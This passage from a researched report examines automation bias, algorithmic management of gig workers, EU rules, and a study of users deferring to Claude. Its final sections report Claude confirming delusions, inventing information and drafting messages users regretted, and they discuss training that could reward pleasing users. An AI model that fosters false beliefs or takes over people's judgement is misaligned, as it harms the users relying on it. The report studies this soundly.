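In a second experiment, Skitka tried several ways to reduce these errors among 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference, and neither did telling students they must check every directive or adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them did help. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary instructions, but they missed as many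 unannounced events as everyone else.

This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Training can apparently reduce commission errors without eliminating them. It makes sense that training had no effect on omission errors, because there is no directive to remind people of what they learned.

Accountability seems to help with both. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. However, according to the review of medical education, an AI's explanations for its recommendations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations.

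A more promising approach is to indicate which recommendations deserve suspicion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, shown to give them realistic expectations. The other was a numerical rating of each recommendation with a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

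The gain is worthwhile if it holds up, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Doctors may have rejected more of the flawed recommendations, accepted more of the sound ones, or both, and the overall score doesn't separate these. Separate rates of overreliance and underreliance would show whether the cues helped doctors tell sound advice from flawed advice or just changed how much they trusted ChatGPT.

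The traffic light also gave doctors a second opinion from three other models, which the control group lacked. They may have done better by deferring to a better machine instead of thinking harder about the case, much as people seemed to do when one AI adviser dissented from the others. This may not matter to the patient as long as the lights are right, but nobody knows what happens when the light is green and the recommendation is wrong. Doctors might then be more likely to accept the error than if they had seen no light. The researchers could test this by deliberately giving some recommendations the wrong colour, and could separate the two cues by showing some doctors only the accuracy figure.

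### Distrust, preference and selective use

Other experiments find that people trust machines too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it do better than the human. They seemed to lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a person who made the same kind of error.

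Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw advice and revised their estimates. They moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people. Experienced forecasters relied less on the algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

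These findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while Dietvorst and colleagues' had. It is harder to explain why Skitka's students and the people in the smoke-filled building kept following machines that had made mistakes. One likely reason is that they had to decide while using the machine, whereas people who choose a forecaster in advance have time to consider its record. Skitka's students had to catch each error while busy with other tasks, and rejecting a directive took more effort than following it. People may therefore be reluctant to adopt a machine but still check it too little once they are using it.

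Professionals can also fail to benefit from a model that outperforms them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. This may not be purely underreliance, because some of the doctors may not have known how to get the best answers from the model.

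People may also follow advice only when it suits their prejudices. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, call this selective adherence and tested it in the Netherlands. Two of their experiments, with 605 and 904 people, compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert, and found that people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This comparison is close to the one needed to test Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection, and the result supports them, although the experiments concerned public administration, not medicine.

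In the larger of these experiments, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. They were selective about which advice to follow, but they used the wrong criterion. In the loan example, someone who accepts every warning about immigrant borrowers and questions every warning about others has different switching rates for different cases, but this doesn't make her predictions more accurate. The people harmed by her errors are also no longer a random selection.

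Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected the same of officials, but a third experiment with 1,345 civil servants found no selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may simply behave differently from the general public. Repeating the experiment several years later, or in a country without such a scandal, would help decide between these explanations.

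### When is it right to defer?

Following a machine is not a failing when it gives better answers than one's own judgement would. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a similar test for whether an authority is legitimate. Roughly, a person should accept a source's directives if following them would probably help her act on the reasons that already apply to her better than her own judgement would. The test concerns whether a source is actually legitimate, which people can misjudge.

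The loan program seems to pass, since the officer would be right in 70 cases by always following it and 65 by ignoring it. But she can also treat its advice as evidence without accepting its authority. For Raz, an authoritative directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. An officer who can tell good advice from bad gets about 79 cases right by continuing to weigh the reasons herself. If she accepts 80% of the program's right corrections, she does better than by always following it, as long as she accepts fewer than about 75% of the wrong ones.

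Checking helps less as machines improve. Suppose the program were right in 95 cases out of 100, again with independent errors. To do better than she would by always following it, the officer would have to accept more than 90% of its valid corrections, even if she caught all its mistakes. Someone slightly too sceptical would do worse than someone who never checked. Raz's test therefore gives different results depending on the person, the machine and the task.

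People can defer to an aid and still reject its obvious errors. Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones with the example of a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without doing the addition. But a total that is off by thousands may look normal. The wrong directives in Skitka's simulator were clear mistakes in this sense, because a glance at a gauge was enough to expose them. The students could have rejected them and still deferred to the aid in general.

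The test also has limits. The loan example counts every error equally, but one mistake in a hospital may outweigh many correct answers. Raz adds that in some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Even if a program were better than its user at predicting which marriage would last, it would not have authority over whom the user should marry.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

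Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, providers must enable the people overseeing a system to keep in mind that they may follow its output automatically or trust it too much, to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

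The article requires providers to make awareness of automation bias possible, not to prevent the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise it for placing this duty on providers alone. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, decide how many cases each employee handles and how much time they get, and these conditions can also cause automation bias. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to competent people.

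The experiments give reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Students in Skitka's experiment still followed more than two in five wrong directives after learning about the problem, and doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment were misled despite 20 hours of training. AHRQ, a US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that human review works only if reviewers are effective and consistent, which they often aren't. A duty to measure overreliance would be more demanding, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the right decision is often unknown outside experiments. Without knowing the right decision, nobody can calculate the rate of overreliance or easily prove that automation bias occurred. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

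For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. Skitka found that having a co-pilot made no difference, which suggests that a second person may not help, but her pairs worked side by side. Two people who check separately may do better if each looks at the evidence and doesn't rely on the other to catch mistakes.

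None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems in the first group that are already on the market before December 2027 will generally have to comply only if they are substantially modified afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amending regulation also weakened a related duty that already applies, so providers and deployers must now support their staff in learning about AI but no longer have to ensure that they know enough about it.

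## Do people take directives from AI at work and in private life?

People in experiments rarely face a penalty for ignoring a machine. Workers who ignore the software that manages their shifts can lose pay or even their jobs, so they may follow its instructions even when they disagree with them. When workers can refuse a platform's recommendations without penalty, experienced ones seem to give those recommendations little weight. In private life, nobody has to follow a chatbot's advice, yet a small share of users ask one to make personal decisions for them, and some regret doing what it suggested.

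### How software directs work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to coordinate workers, for example by assigning tasks, setting hours or rating performance. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) described how Uber and Lyft drivers responded to it when ride-hailing was still new, and it has since spread to ordinary jobs. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports a survey of all member states from 2024 and 2025, in which algorithms allocated work schedules for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. In Poland, 40% of workers received their tasks this way. Eurofound's *A new world of work* gives lower figures. In that survey, 16% said that a computer program allocated their tasks to a large or some extent, and 10% said that one determined when they worked. The two surveys probably asked the question differently.

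The Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work* reports that 4% of German workers and 11% of Spanish workers in an earlier survey "follow automated instructions or directions at work". This seems to count people whose jobs include such instructions, whether or not they always obey them, so the figures don't show how many workers comply.

Delivery and driving apps can penalise workers for refusing work. Tech Policy Press explains that delivery drivers have only seconds to accept or decline an order, and that declining too often lowers their acceptance rate and may reduce the number of orders they get later. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes research by Human Rights Watch in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings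 and put their accounts at risk. Their fear is understandable, since nearly a third of the platform workers the organisation surveyed in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

People may also do things that no message tells them to do in order to meet a target. Futurism describes a study of thousands of comments about speeding on forums for delivery drivers. The main work-related reason drivers gave for speeding was their on-time rate, because those who miss too many deadlines face deactivation. The study suggests that some drivers comply with the app by breaking the speed limit, but it can't show how common this is, because people who post on these forums may be unusually frustrated.

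### What workers do when they are free to refuse

Some platforms recommend work without requiring anyone to take it. In *Learning on the Go*, Jiang and Sinchaisri (2025) analysed 1.2 million orders that 5,292 gig workers completed for a delivery company in New York City between November 2022 and October 2023. The app marked some orders as recommended, but workers could choose any order in their area. The researchers compared each order a worker took with the others available in the hour before. They estimated how much a recommendation raised an order's chance of being chosen, after accounting for features such as its pay and how well the worker knew the store.

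Among workers who completed at least 129 orders, recommendations clearly affected behaviour during the first 53. After that, their effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The drop came before any of these workers had left, so it can't be explained by the most compliant ones quitting early. This pattern fits informational influence, because newcomers have little else to go on, while experienced workers can rely on what they have learned. If workers had followed the recommendations out of respect for the platform's authority, their behaviour would probably have changed less with experience.

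These workers still used other help from the platform. More than half of their orders came in pairs that an algorithm had bundled into one trip, a higher share than among workers who left sooner. They may have found the bundles more useful than the recommendations. But about 60% of all orders came in bundles, so they may also have had few good alternatives.

Drivers also seem to compare a machine's advice with what they and others already know. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a large Asian ride-hailing platform that recommended where drivers should go next. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation if it conflicted with their own experience of that place and time. They were also less likely to follow it if other drivers were going elsewhere, perhaps because they assumed those drivers had information the algorithm lacked.

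Ignoring the software can be a mistake. In *Trust under Pressure*, Karamshetty, Kyung and colleagues (2025) studied Baedal Minjok, South Korea's largest food-delivery platform, which introduced an optional AI system that assigned deliveries to drivers, who otherwise chose their own. Using it reduced accident rates by 60%. But drivers who had an accident while using the system were less likely to use it afterwards, unless they already had a lot of experience with it. They may have blamed it for the accident.

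*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) summarises a study by Sun and colleagues of warehouse workers whose software recommended a box size for each package. Sometimes workers ignored the recommendation because the algorithm lacked information and its solution was impossible. At other times the recommendation would have worked but required more effort. An employer therefore couldn't judge from the rate of noncompliance alone whether workers were right to ignore the software.

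Workers can also appear to comply when they haven't. Another study in the same review, by Arora and colleagues, examined delivery drivers who reported deliveries as failed without attempting them. They did this more often when earlier attempts at the address had failed, when the customer was unlikely to complain, and when a delivery would probably succeed the next day. Ride-hailing drivers can get around the software in other ways, such as cancelling rides, switching between apps, or logging on only after entering an area with higher fares.

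Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul analysed 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers often departed from the fastest route, largely because they preferred nearby stops. This does not show that the couriers disobeyed directions. The researchers calculated the routes themselves and did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so the couriers may never have seen those routes. A 2018 study by Li and Phillips, which the researchers cite, comes closer to measuring compliance, and found that 75% of deliveries did not follow the prescribed order.

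### Why obeying under threat says little about authority

Suppose an app offers a driver $6 for a trip that will cost her $9 in time and petrol. She would lose $3 on the trip, but refusing it raises her chance of losing her account, which is worth $2,000 to her, by half a percentage point. Refusing would therefore cost her $10 on average, so she accepts. She would do the same if the app had picked the trip by tossing a coin, because the penalty gives her a reason to accept no matter who or what gives the directive.

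The driver may also see the app as an authority, but her behaviour can't show this, because incentives (the I in the CRISP framework) are enough to explain it. She may be complying only in Kelman's narrow sense, in which case she would stop if the platform stopped keeping track. A refusal would be equally hard to interpret, because she might accept that the platform is entitled to assign work and still decide that she can't afford to drive for $6.

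Evidence on pay suggests that many gig workers weigh each offer. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of nearly 2 million delivery tasks in which higher pay led drivers to accept tasks faster, though each further increase had less effect. Features such as the route mattered too. Accepting every trip may even reduce drivers' earnings per trip. Kala (2025) found that average earnings per trip fell when Uber began to set pay by algorithm, and fell further for drivers who rejected fewer trips. Kala suggests that the algorithm learned from drivers' decisions how little each would accept. Drivers who suspect this have a reason to reject some trips as a way of bargaining, which would make their acceptance rate an even poorer guide to what they think of the app.

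Workers who follow software because they recognise an authority may be deferring to their employer rather than to the software. A nurse may follow an automated roster because she accepts that the hospital sets her hours, and participants in Manitoba may have obeyed a robot because they accepted the university's authority. In experiments with imagined AI supervisors, the supervisor controls pay and promotions on the company's behalf, so participants may also be responding to the company's authority.

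A platform could test how much the penalty for declining trips matters by suspending it for a random group of drivers for a month while keeping pay and orders the same. If they accepted far fewer trips, fear of the penalty would explain much of their earlier compliance. If little changed, habit, trust or perceived legitimacy might matter more. The platform could then tell half of the drivers that the same assignments came from a human dispatcher, to see whether the source mattered.

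### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's Platform Work Directive limits what software can do to workers who refuse its instructions. The EU adopted it on 14 October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*). Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or fire a worker. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Workers also gain the right to have a human review significant automated decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Platforms may still use software to assign work, but may not process data about workers' emotional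 or psychological state.

The directive also presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. *A window of opportunity at risk* points out that the final text leaves member states to define when a platform counts as an employer, so protection may vary between countries.

Most workers will have to wait for the protections of the EU's Platform Work Directive, because all but four member states missed the deadline to implement it, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.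 Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected key provisions of the Czech law to take effect on 1 January 2027. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Germany's upper house had asked the government for a draft before the deadline, as Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) note in *Employees without Employers*.

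Platforms already face some limits without the new rules. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. But requiring a human decision may not help much if automation bias leads reviewers to confirm whatever the software recommends.

The directive also covers only platforms. A warehouse employee whose tasks come from an algorithm can face similar control without the same protection, and the Joint Research Centre argues that the policy debate should extend to such workers.

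The uneven start of the new rules could at least help researchers. If drivers in a country with the rules began to refuse more unsafe rides than drivers in a neighbouring country without them, this would suggest that fear of automatic suspension had kept the first group compliant.

### How researchers looked for deference to Claude

People don't lose their accounts for ignoring a chatbot's advice about a relationship, so those who follow it must have other reasons. Their conversations offer some clues. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they had access to data that outsiders rarely see, but the company was also studying its own product.

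The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions rather than whether they happened.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of potential distortion and on four conditions that might make it more likely. One of these conditions was authority projection, in which a user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. Opus also summarised the behaviour it found, and the researchers grouped similar summaries to look for patterns.

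The table gives approximate rates from the study and from Anthropic's summary of it.

| What Opus rated | What a severe case looks like | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
| Potential for distorted action | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
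| Potential for distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential for distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |

The rates depend heavily on the topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations. People who use a chatbot mainly to write code may therefore hardly ever defer to it on personal matters, while others do so regularly. The study counted conversations rather than users, so it can't show how many people are in either group.

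The ratings are also rough. Opus came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The first filter also missed roughly one in ten of the conversations it should have passed on. People use different chatbots in different ways, so one week of Claude conversations can't establish the rates for other products.

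### Do users who call a chatbot "Master" obey it?

In mild authority projection, a user might call Claude the expert on some subject. This is close to informational influence, since people can defer to an expert on one question and still make their own decisions. Moderate cases include statements like "you know better than me". Severe cases sound much more like obedience, with users calling Claude "Master" or "guru", asking permission for everyday decisions and saying that they submitted to its judgement.

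Some of these users were probably role-playing. Severe authority projection was about twice as common as moderate, and this was the only scale on which severe cases outnumbered moderate ones. If people gradually came to defer more, we would expect more moderate cases than severe ones. The summaries of severe cases mention role-play, and people may call a chatbot "Master" in a game without doing anything it says.

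Opus also misread some conversations. When the researchers sorted 539 conversations by the role the user gave Claude, the most common was expert, mentor or adviser. The second most common was the reverse of authority projection, with the user as master and Claude as servant. The rate of 1 in 3,900 may therefore be too high, but people who do whatever Claude suggests may never say anything that reveals it.

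Users had asked for most of the directives in these conversations. In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted action, Claude most often supplied complete scripts, such as a message ready to send to a partner, and less often gave direct commands. Users asked questions like "what should I do" and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. This is almost the reverse of Milgram's experiment, where people tried to stop and the experimenter told them to go on.

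People may ask a chatbot for directives without seeing it as an authority. A man who asks for help with a difficult message to his sister may think only that Claude writes better than he does. If he sent a message he disagreed with because Claude had told him to, that would be better evidence that he saw it as an authority. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference isn't harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors, for example.

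### What users did next, and how they rated it

Some users came back and said they regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, or coached them to write, to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some reported that the messages had damaged relationships or made conflicts worse.

Opus found signs that distorted action had actually occurred in 0.018% of conversations, or about 1 in 5,600. That is roughly one for every fifty conversations with moderate or severe potential for it. This is not a compliance rate, because it leaves out people who followed Claude's advice and were happy with the result, as well as those who regretted it but never told Claude. The number of people who regretted following the advice is therefore probably higher, and the number who followed it must be much higher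 still.

Signs that users had adopted false beliefs were more common, at 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users acted on their beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. Most expressed no regret, so they would have seen no reason to distrust the next piece of advice.

Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, signs that the distortion had occurred were more common when the user treated Claude as an authority. This is the study's most direct evidence that seeing a chatbot as an authority makes people more likely to act on what it says, but it is weak. The same model rated both the user's deference and the signs of distortion from the same transcript, so a remark like "you made me do stupid things" could have raised both ratings. Users in a crisis may also be more likely to look for an authority and to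 act rashly.

To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs. The lower share is partly a result of the method, because Opus looked for expressions of regret among those signs, and someone who has just told Claude that they regret its advice is unlikely to give it a thumbs up.

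Moderate and severe potential for distortion also became more common in the rated conversations over that year. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, people had become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people had started leaving ratings.

The favourable ratings matter because AI companies use people's preferences to train their models. A chatbot trained to please users in the moment might learn to make their decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to elicit replies in which Claude took over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies the program scored highest did not substantially change how often Claude did this. On this evidence, ordinary training may not make the problem much worse, but it can't be relied on to fix it.
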